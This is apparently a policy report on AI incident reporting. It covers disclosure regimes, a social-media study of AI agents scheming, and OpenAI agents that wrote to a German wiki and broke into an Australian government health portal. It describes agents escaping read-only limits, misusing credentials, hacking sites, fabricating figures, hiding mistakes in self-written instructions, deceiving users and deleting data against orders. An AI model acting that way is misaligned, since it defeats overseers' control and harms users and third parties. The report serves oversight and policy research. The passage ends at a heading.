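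Mandatory systems mostly cover severe harm, such as aircraft accidents and serious hospital errors. They can produce many reports. Manufacturers of medical devices, who must report certain malfunctions and injuries, submit an estimated 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. After US states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care. But in US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap, and this makes the data hard to combine.

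Few industries know what share of incidents goes unreported, and estimates vary widely. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported in systems that relied mainly on doctors to volunteer reports. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 9% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US went unreported.

A bird strike is usually obvious, and several people can report it. The wildlife strike records drew on at least ten systems besides the main one, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and extra details for another 7%. By contrast, a doctor may not realise that a drug caused a patient's rash, and if the doctor doesn't report it, probably nobody will. A driverless car crash resembles a bird strike, but an unfair credit decision is much more like the rash, so a regulator should expect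 most such cases to go unreported whatever the law requires.

### What AI companies have disclosed so far

Since 2023 the AIID's editors have tagged documents in which a developer or deployer publicly responds to an incident. They hoped that companies would explain what had gone wrong, as software firms do with security flaws. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the database as it stood in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses, but 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the database's definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Others were comments that journalists or regulators had obtained from a company, which often blamed a supplier or the user.

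Only five were official responses that a company had volunteered. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and a security firm's report on a robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Richards and colleagues found that in these responses the companies said they intended to learn but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently. The true number is probably higher, because a company's statement counts only if someone submits it and an editor tags it. Even so, the companies were not using the database to share lessons with each other.

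US securities filings offer another way to measure disclosure. Listed companies must use them to describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these filings named the kinds of harm that the companies' AI systems later caused.

They gathered incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, removed duplicates and events without harm, and were left with 9,001. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. LLMs sorted the incidents and the risks described in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and people checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made an annual filing before the incident and another regular filing after it, so the researchers could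 see whether the company had named that type of risk beforehand, and whether it named the type or reported the incident afterwards.

| Result | Type of risk named before? | Disclosed afterwards? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

The law requires companies to disclose only risks that matter to investors, so a company can have "missed" an incident without breaking the law or hiding it. In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had named in its filings the type of risk involved in the chatbot case, but not the type involved in the news outlets' loss of traffic.

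Across the data, companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The inequality would predict this gap, because a customer injured by a faulty product can sue, but few people have a claim against a company when disinformation harms a whole country. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could use fines to turn such harms into financial risks, which companies would then have to disclose.

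"Covered" is also a weak standard, since a general warning about the company's AI could be enough. The companies reported the actual incident in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). On the other hand, the 50% figure depends on how finely one sorts the risks. The share of incidents missed falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts.

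Allmendinger and colleagues classed 68% of the incidents from 2022 as missed, but 26% of those from January to June 2026. Companies may have become more candid, or their lawyers may have added standard warnings about AI. Standard warnings spread in a similar way after US regulators issued guidance on cybersecurity risks in 2011. Companies began to list those risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the warnings became less useful for predicting later breaches. The study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

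### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a German wiki, but did not acknowledge this publicly until September 2026, after outside researchers had described it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the company then promised a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what its developer or user intended. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI explained that the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web accepted that the distinction was real, because the Hugging Face breach had security consequences for another company, while the wiki activity had looked to OpenAI like a research finding.

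Researchers and safety regulators have different reporting habits. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI admitting that it often waited until it could combine several cases in one report, or added them to the documents it publishes with new models. This is reasonable for research, since researchers can learn more from several cases than from one. But an official who needs to know that agents can write to other people's websites should not have to wait for the next model release. Treating misalignment as research also makes it easier to stay silent, because scientists are not usually accused of a cover-up when they have not yet published a finding.

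OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026. Under it, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what is still unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes the framework's three tracks.

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
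|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex; may require notifying third parties or a wider safety review | None |

OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the third track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). So the framework sets no deadline for the kind of case governments most need to hear about. It is reasonable to hold back some details, because the affected company needs time to repair its systems and a full account could help attackers, but a short first notice would still be possible. Such a notice would fit OpenAI's aim, quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*, of publishing reports even before it has fully explained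 or fixed the behaviour.

OpenAI published six reports with the framework:

- An unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into summaries that it used to continue its own work. One included the line "You do not answer to corporations or governments". OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions into its summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user.
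- A model looking for earnings figures in a California county used someone's exposed access key without permission. It still could not find the figures, so it made them up.
- A model had correctly worked out which lakes exceeded a certain size, but it needed a web page to cite. It uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.
- Agents used a software repository as a message board.
- Agents told to work only with local files shared them through a public file-hosting site.

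Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates between 25 May and 9 August 2026, so OpenAI took between five and 16 weeks to publish these cases. The first two tracks would have allowed about two and a half weeks at most. But a publication deadline cannot shorten the time it takes to discover an incident, which can be longer. The earliest case dates from October 2025 and was apparently the lake upload, which OpenAI did not discover until the following May.

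The reports are useful evidence that such behaviour happens, but OpenAI warned that they do not show how often. The company also chose which cases to publish, and technical staff will decide which flagged cases become public in future. If OpenAI published the number of flags and of cases on each track, outsiders could at least see how much it leaves out.

The framework makes concealment slightly riskier, because OpenAI has now made a public promise that it can be caught breaking. It can also make the company look worse than less open competitors. ITPro's headline was about "six more rogue AI incidents", while developers that had published nothing got no headline. A common standard would reduce this disadvantage. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late, and that OpenAI plans to develop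 more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

### Employees, users and people who never find out

An employee who reports a problem risks their career, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Wei and Heim found that fear of being identified is a main reason individuals stay silent, even in anonymous systems. Fear of one reporting system can also discourage people from using another. If the law requires a company to pass on the names of people who report internally, staff may stop telling the company too, and the rule could then reduce the information it depends on.

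California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who noticed the prescription agent's dosing fault would probably not be protected, both because of their job and because the harm is far too small, though general employment law might help. The EU AI Act extends the Union's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, which is less useful for near misses because they often involve no breach.

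Some employees resign and speak publicly instead. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that people in the industry had good reason to fear that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Such warnings show officials how worried some insiders are, but they seldom describe a specific event that a regulator could investigate.

People often report problems to the business that served them rather than to the government. In a European Commission poll about faulty consumer products, 81% of people who had a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. Complaints about AI will probably also go to the organization that runs the system, such as a clinic or bank. The model's developer may hear of only a few, and the government of even fewer. Wei and Heim note that some developers have no channel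 for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always include a question about what the harm was. China requires AI companies to provide such a channel for users, and SB 53 created one for the public to report to the state.

None of these channels helps people who don't know that AI harmed them. A rejected loan applicant cannot report an unfair model if the refusal letter does not mention one. Telling people that an AI system was used in a decision would increase reporting more than a better complaints form would. The EU's rules for high-risk systems require this disclosure, but the requirement will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

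### Mandatory, voluntary or mixed reporting

The case for mandatory reporting is strongest for serious harm, because reporters then have the most to lose by speaking, so the penalties for concealment need to be high. A common rule also stops companies from gaining an advantage over more open competitors by staying silent. But companies tend to report only what the definition of an incident requires, and a definition broad enough to catch every early warning could overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports.

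Voluntary systems suit near misses, which are far more common than harmful incidents. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Most of these events don't call for punishment, so a government can offer confidentiality with little harm to justice. But voluntary reports can't support reliable statistics, because the people who submit them are not typical. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that relying on voluntary reporting in healthcare had left incidents missing and produced data that analysts could not compare.

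Dixon and Frase propose combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from organisations and individuals, and reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. All reports would contain a standard set of information, and an independent board would investigate the most significant incidents. Besides widening coverage, reports from the public raise the chance that a company's unreported incidents will be discovered, which gives the company more reason to make its mandatory reports on time.

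The main difficulty is that a company will not describe its mistakes freely to an agency that may fine it for them, so a system for learning from incidents needs a different design from one for punishing them. Wei and Heim found that systems serving both purposes are rare, and that governments may need a separate system for each. The US has part of such an arrangement for AI. NIST, which receives the voluntary reports about AI agents, does not regulate AI companies, just as NASA does not regulate airlines. However, NIST's guidance cannot stop a court or a state attorney general from using what a company discloses. Only legislation could give AI companies protection like pilots have.

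On this evidence, the best design for AI seems to be mandatory reporting of serious harm and of intrusions into outsiders' systems, combined with a protected channel for near misses. The rules would need to define carefully which incidents belong in each, because a company could otherwise report a serious failure through the protected channel to avoid punishment. Aviation's protection excludes accidents and crimes for this reason, so a pilot cannot escape their consequences by reporting them to NASA.

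## Searching the open internet for unreported AI behaviour

Even well-designed reporting rules miss incidents that a company has not noticed or does not think it has to report. Outsiders can sometimes find these on the open internet, because users post about what an AI system did and AI agents leave traces on the websites they visit. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, collected millions of social media posts to look for such incidents. A small group of independent researchers searched for traces left by agents and found thousands of messages that OpenAI's agents had posted on a German wiki.

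### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

CLTR published *Scheming in the wild* in April 2026, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Its researchers searched for transcripts on X (formerly Twitter) because many people who use AI at work post there. A transcript is a record of what a user typed and what the AI system wrote or did. Some are links that a chatbot creates when a user shares a conversation. Others are screenshots, which can also show what an agent did outside a chat, such as on someone's computer.

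| Stage | What happens | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A search finds posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mention AI, contain a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | A cheap LLM discards posts that look irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | A stronger LLM, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each post and its images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9; the study keeps real-world cases that score at least 5 | 895 posts |
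| Removing duplicates | Software groups posts about the same event, and a review corrects the larger groups | 698 incidents |

The search used more than 1,000 keywords, including "sabotage", "without permission" and "yikes", so most of what it found was irrelevant. The screening model's instructions were to keep anything borderline, while the scoring model's were to choose the lower score when unsure, treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, and give 0 to any post without a transcript. The scoring model also had to mark down jokes, adverts, complaints about political bias, and chats in which the user had provoked the behaviour.

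| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, with ordinary explanations less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour that was limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
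| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

The study calls these incidents "scheming-related" because they involve misalignment, concealment or both. An agent that deletes files against instructions can qualify even if it hides nothing, so the total of 698 incidents is not a count of scheming. Some cases look like deception. When an agent running on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot could not start Claude Opus as its user had asked, it pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Grok, xAI's chatbot, spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist.

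In the case that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The evidence is unusually good because the maintainer wrote his own account and the agent's owner released its instructions. Those instructions did not explicitly call for this behaviour.

To remove duplicates, the software first grouped posts with similar wording. It then merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, which left 690 incidents. Every group with three or more posts was then reviewed, and the paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for this step. The review split some groups and merged others, bringing the final total to 698. One event, in which an agent deleted hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring her commands to stop, accounted for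 112 posts and therefore more than half of the 197 duplicates removed.

The review sometimes counted the same incident more than once. It recorded five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, although two described the same deleted database, two described the same wiped codebase, and the fifth was a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The database deletion also appears to be one that made the news in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few errors like these barely change the total, but the study dates incidents by when they were posted, which can be long after they happened.

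### Checking the scores

Two experts scored 52 posts by hand to test the LLM. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts, at 0.77.

This is a good result, but it doesn't show that Claude judges these posts better than an expert does. The researchers compared Claude with the experts' consensus, usually the average of their two scores, which should be steadier than either expert's scores.

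The test was also too small to measure rare errors, which matter a great deal when nearly all the posts are irrelevant. If Claude wrongly scored one in 1,000 of the 183,420 screened posts at 5 or more, about 183 of the 895 posts counted as credible, or one in five, would be mistakes. A check on 52 posts would probably not reveal an error rate that low.

Some transcripts are also hard for anyone to interpret. In several of the study's examples, the AI system "admitted" to deception when the user confronted it, but a model may confess simply because an angry user seems to expect it. The paper advises similar caution about a model's written reasoning. Evidence of what the agent did, such as a log of deleted files, is more reliable.

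### A fivefold rise in five months

The study found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed screening rose 1.7-fold, from about 31,000 to 53,000, and the number of negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. The rise in incidents is far too large to be due to chance, and more talk about AI misbehaviour would not explain all of it.

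A steady rate of scoring errors would not explain the rise either. If one in 1,000 screened posts were a false alarm, there would be about 31 false alarms among the first month's 65 incidents and 53 among the last month's 319. Genuine cases would have risen from 34 to 266, or nearly eightfold. A steady error rate would make the rise look smaller than it was, although an increasing error rate could exaggerate it.

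Growth in the use of agents is a more serious alternative. During the study, companies released several models built for agentic work, and OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, appeared in November 2025. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) described developers and startups deploying a new wave of agents in February, when the study's last month began. OpenClaw agents deleted the emails and attacked the matplotlib maintainer. Neither could have happened in the study's first weeks, because OpenClaw did not yet exist.

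Users may also have become more likely to notice and post about misbehaviour. After one story about a disobedient agent goes viral, other users know what to look for and may expect an audience for their own screenshots. Adjusting for the 1.7-fold rise in related posts corrects for this only roughly, because those posts include much vague commentary. A better correction would use the share of people who post good evidence after seeing an agent misbehave, which nobody has measured.

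Suppose that by the end of the study, agents carried out three times as many tasks and users were 1.6 times as likely to post evidence when something went wrong. The count would rise 4.8-fold even if agents misbehaved at the same rate per task. Both increases are invented, but plausible for a period in which agents spread so quickly.

The scoring threshold adds more uncertainty. About 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5, and each higher score was much rarer than the one below it. If that pattern continues downwards, there were probably more than 1,000 cases at 4, just below the threshold. If Claude rated one in ten of those a point too high, the total would wrongly include over 100 incidents. The 4.9-fold figure covers all scores together, and a similar rise among the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more would be more convincing.

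The CLTR researchers accept most of these objections. They say their method cannot separate the possible causes, which include more capable models, wider adoption, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to misbehave. They argue that the data are still useful, like those from the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines and nobody can verify every report. The comparison is fair for spotting new problems, but a medicines regulator can also estimate how many people take a drug, whereas CLTR had no count of the tasks agents performed.

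The researchers also think the true number of such incidents is almost certainly higher than their count. They are very likely right, since most people who see odd behaviour never post about it, and employees often cannot share screenshots of their work. Many technology professionals use X, so the data probably over-represent coding agents and under-represent AI used in healthcare, education and government. A clinic whose prescription agent lied about checking a dose, for example, probably wouldn't post the transcript. The researchers suggest adding Reddit and the software platform GitHub, which would improve coverage but still leave out most clinics.

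According to the study, the AI Incident Database (AIID) had captured only a small fraction of the same incidents, though it gives no figure. This supports searching social media, but the gap partly reflects the AIID's criteria for inclusion. Its editors require harm or near harm, and an agent that falsely claims to have saved a file may not cause enough of either to qualify.

The study is strongest as evidence that agents in ordinary use, outside laboratories, have got round restrictions, given themselves extra permissions and deceived users or other AI systems. Most of the harm was small or reversible. In the worst cases, such as an agent deleting a live system that held two and a half years of students' work, the researchers thought poor understanding of instructions might explain the behaviour better than scheming.

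### The message board on DseWiki

After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen began looking for other AI agents on the internet. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes their description of the search. They asked Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, what kinds of website might let an agent leave text even if the agent was only supposed to read. Its answers included old wikis, and the researchers used a script to explore each category further. In late August they found DseWiki, a 25-year-old German programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in a decade.

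collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* gives a best guess at what happened. OpenAI had set its agents timed research questions and allowed them to read the web but not write on it. The agents found a way to write on a wiki anyway, and used it to share answers and ways round their restrictions.

The first links appeared on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed them and began cleaning up what looked like spam. Activity jumped on 16 June, and the agents made around 13,000 edits over the next week, some of which created backup copies of pages that they expected the moderator to delete. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

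The researchers had several clues to who was running the agents:

- About half the agents used names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone could have chosen these names.
- Of roughly 17,000 edits, 98.5% came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. OpenAI uses Azure, but so do many other companies.
- Within minutes of an edit, OpenAI's own tool for reading web pages usually fetched the same page. This points to OpenAI's models, though a customer could have been running them.
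- More than 3,700 agent names appeared over six weeks, which would have been an unusually expensive project for anyone outside an AI company.
- From 21 June, people using internet addresses registered to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters visited the wiki. The edits stopped the next day.

The last clue is the strongest, because it connects the wiki to OpenAI's staff as well as to its products. The other four would be weak on their own, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all five.

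The researchers published on 4 September. That day the Reuters journalists Seetharaman and Satter reported that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). OpenAI replied that it could not comment on a report it had not seen. It confirmed the next day that the agents were its own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). OpenAI said in its statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that the agents "wrote to several internet sites", but it did not name the sites or give the date it found out. OpenAI published its framework for disclosing such cases 11 days later.

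The public evidence had other gaps. The researchers could read what the agents wrote on the wiki but not their private reasoning, so they could not tell whether the task was part of training or a test. Some deleted pages are lost because the wiki does not keep very short edits. But its logs record when each surviving edit was made, so its dates are far more reliable than those of the OECD monitor's duplicate entries, which are off by two or three years.

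### Later finds on other sites

Other people began searching within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers, which says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

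Other counts of the websites the agents used differ. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) includes a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, where agents made almost 30 edits. *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman) covers the work of six investigators or groups. One researcher counted 18 new sites and Von Arx's group counted 23, but Reuters could not verify every claim.

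Most investigators looked for text or usernames identical to those on DseWiki, or for work on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. A long, unusual string that appears on two sites in the same week is good evidence of a connection, while a shared topic is much weaker evidence. Axios reported that most of the finds were small, that many lacked independent confirmation, and that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI did not answer Reuters' question about the number of sites.

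The investigators largely agreed on a core group of sites, but most had started from the same wiki data. Their agreement is therefore as weak a sign of completeness as the overlap between two news-based databases. Agents from another company, with different names and tasks, would probably not have matched at all. Von Arx told Reuters that her group had no idea how much more there was.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) later searched a different source, the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, they concluded that AI agents had been using the service to get round limits on their internet access since at least 6 March 2026, more than two months before the first posts on DseWiki. They also found similar activity from November 2025, but were less confident that the same agents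 were responsible.

The records also included attempts to break into the websites of three public data providers, one of them an Australian government health agency. The agents had been trying to retrieve ordinary statistics and turned to hacking when normal requests failed. Cable and colleagues linked two of the attempts to the agents on DseWiki through shared targets, methods and timing, but did not directly link the third. They found no sign that any attempt had succeeded, though the public records were incomplete.

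On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The announcement probably concerned some of the same activity, but it does not show who was responsible for the rest of the records, which contain tens of thousands of scans and continue until September.

### Behaviour that leaves no public trace

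The agents on DseWiki were visible because they had written on a public site that kept its logs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated on a message board inside OpenAI's systems, where no internet search could have found their messages. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had to work at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to study that episode. When an internal test goes wrong without affecting anything outside the company, the public will learn of it only if the company or an employee reveals it.

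Private use of AI is just as hard to see. A bank's AI agents may handle thousands of cases a day on its own network, under contracts that forbid staff from sharing screenshots. The bank may have excellent records of the agents' mistakes, but researchers who search X or old wikis will not find those records.

Users also have to notice a problem before they can post about it. Every deception in the CLTR data is one that somebody caught or suspected, so the method is worst at finding the agents that deceive people most successfully. Suppose agents deceive their users 1,000 times in a year, and the users notice 200 cases and post about ten. If deceptions double to 2,000 the next year but agents get better at hiding them, users might notice only 100 and post about five, so the public count would halve.

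A fall in the number of posts would be poor evidence that agents had become more honest. Officials would need to compare it with a measure that does not depend on users, such as random checks of companies' logs.

### Privacy, platform access and fakes

CLTR collected nearly 3.4 million posts to find 895 credible ones, or about 3,800 for each one it kept. The researchers removed usernames and account numbers before anyone reviewed the posts, and used only LLMs that do not keep the data for training. They reasoned that people who post such transcripts want others to examine them. This argument is persuasive for the 895 posts, but less so for the millions of others that contained an AI term, a word expressing alarm and a picture. The paper lists the identification numbers of the posts it uses as examples, which readers could use to find the people who wrote them. People might object more strongly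 if a government agency ran the same search.

The wiki researchers faced a similar problem because DseWiki publishes its visitors' internet addresses, which helped to identify OpenAI's staff but also exposes anyone else who visits. The researchers therefore put up their own copy of the agents' pages, tried to remove personal information, and left out ordinary users' edits.

This kind of monitoring also depends on access that other people control. X can change its prices or its rules on data collection, and a change halfway through a study could be mistaken for a change in how AI systems behave. A site owner can delete the evidence for good reasons, as DseWiki's moderator began to do in June. Researchers can reduce these risks by using several platforms and saving copies early, though saving more data makes the privacy problem worse.

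Screenshots are the easiest evidence to fake, because anyone can edit an image. CLTR considers links to shared chats much more reliable, since they open the conversation on the AI company's own website. But even a genuine transcript can mislead if the user told the agent to misbehave in a part they left out. CLTR instructed its scoring model to look for signs of this, but the model received only the post and its images.

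Early in 2026, Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, claimed to have 1.5 million of them. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind these agents, and a flaw in the site let people post as any agent. A reader could not reliably tell from a post whether an agent had written it unprompted, an owner had told the agent what to write, or a person had written it directly.

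The DseWiki evidence is harder to fake because it includes thousands of edits and server records made months before anyone was looking for them. But since 4 September, anyone has been able to copy the agents' names and phrases from the published data, so a matching message is much better evidence if independent records show it existed before that date.

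## Delays between an incident and a government's response

OpenAI's agents posted their first links on the German wiki in May 2026, but no outside researcher recognised them until late August. Evidence that old can still prove that something happened, but by then it is usually too late to limit the damage. The time between an incident and a government's response has five parts:

1. Event to detection, which ends when someone notices what happened.
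2. Detection to notification, which ends when that person or company tells an authority.
3. Notification to reading, which ends when an official opens the message.
4. Reading to escalation, which ends when that official tells someone with the power or expertise to respond.
5. Escalation to action.

The company usually controls most of the first two intervals and the government the other three.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

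In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) describes one task, which was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it tried and failed to reach non-public data at one health agency, then broke into a portal where Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes statistics. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

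On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, at a senator's request. The technology magazine Information Age used them to reconstruct the timeline.

| Interval | What happened (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Length | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | The agent breaks in between 4 and 5 am on 19 June. OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by 12 August | 54 days | 54 |
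| Detection to notification | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September | 29 days | 83 |
| Notification to reading | Staff find the email by 2.12 pm on 11 September | 1 day | 84 |
| Reading to escalation | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency, on 15 September. A minister's staff tell the prime minister's office on 19 September | 4 days; 8 days | 88; 92 |
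| Escalation to action | Services Australia takes the portal offline 34 minutes after telling the directorate. The prime minister's announcement reaches Australians on 24 September, five days after his office heard | 34 minutes; 5 days | 88; 97 |

OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 92 days before the prime minister's office heard about the incident, and the government for nine. The split between the first two intervals is less certain because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. Its staff may have noticed it somewhat earlier and then waited longer than 29 days.

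Some accounts, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, give 84 days between the breach and the email. The breach happened on 18 June in California (19 June in Australia), and the email went out on 9 September in California (10 September in Australia). The gap is 83 days in either time zone, and the extra day comes from combining the Californian date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.

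The longest interval could easily have been longer, because OpenAI found the breach only after the attack on Hugging Face in July led it to review old test and training runs, of which there were billions. By October it was checking runs from as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), so any incident it finds from that month will be almost a year old.

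Services Australia could also have noticed the intrusion itself. In September, its security team checked OpenAI's account against its own logs, so it had apparently kept some record of the agent's visit. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. Searching social media for transcripts, which can be quicker than waiting for news coverage, would not have helped here because no user was watching the test.

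OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and it received hoaxes. They found the message on a Friday afternoon, began validating it on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. They rated the incident's impact as "low".

That rating was understandable for a portal that held no patient records, but it may help to explain why word of the incident spread slowly. On 19 September a minister's aide asked the agency's head of information security whether he had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. He had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem, and he offered to contact the institute the following week. The institute contacted him soon afterwards. Services Australia had assessed the incident as a website flaw, but for an institute that studies what AI agents can do, it was important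 that a model had broken into a government website unprompted, however little it took.

### What a deadline would have changed

The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that Australia's review of the breach is considering whether AI companies should have to report such incidents. If Australia had already had a 15-day limit, as California does for most critical safety incidents, and it ran from the day the company became aware, OpenAI would have had to send its email by 27 August, 14 days earlier than it did. A one-day limit would have required the email by 13 August, 28 days earlier.

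| Change | Days saved | Prime minister's office hears after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92 days |
| 15-day limit from awareness | 14 | 78 days |
| One-day limit from awareness | 28 | 64 days |
| Detection on the day of the breach, but no limit | 54 | 38 days |
| Detection on the day of the breach and a one-day limit | 82 | 10 days |

The calculation assumes that the government would still have taken nine days. This is reasonable for the first two deadlines because 13 August, 27 August and 10 September were all Thursdays, so a weekend would have interrupted the work at the same point.

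A deadline would have reduced the danger to the portal by a larger proportion. The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident. A 15-day deadline would have cut that to 20 days, and a one-day deadline to six.

The time saved depends on what counts as awareness. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If the law started the clock only once a company had confirmed what happened, OpenAI could have argued that it was still doing so in late August, and a 15-day limit might have saved no time. A legislature could avoid this by starting the clock at the first credible sign of an intrusion.

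A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, but better monitoring might have. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. If so, those systems would save more time than either deadline, although the company would still need a reason to pass the warning on.

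### Whether waiting made the report better

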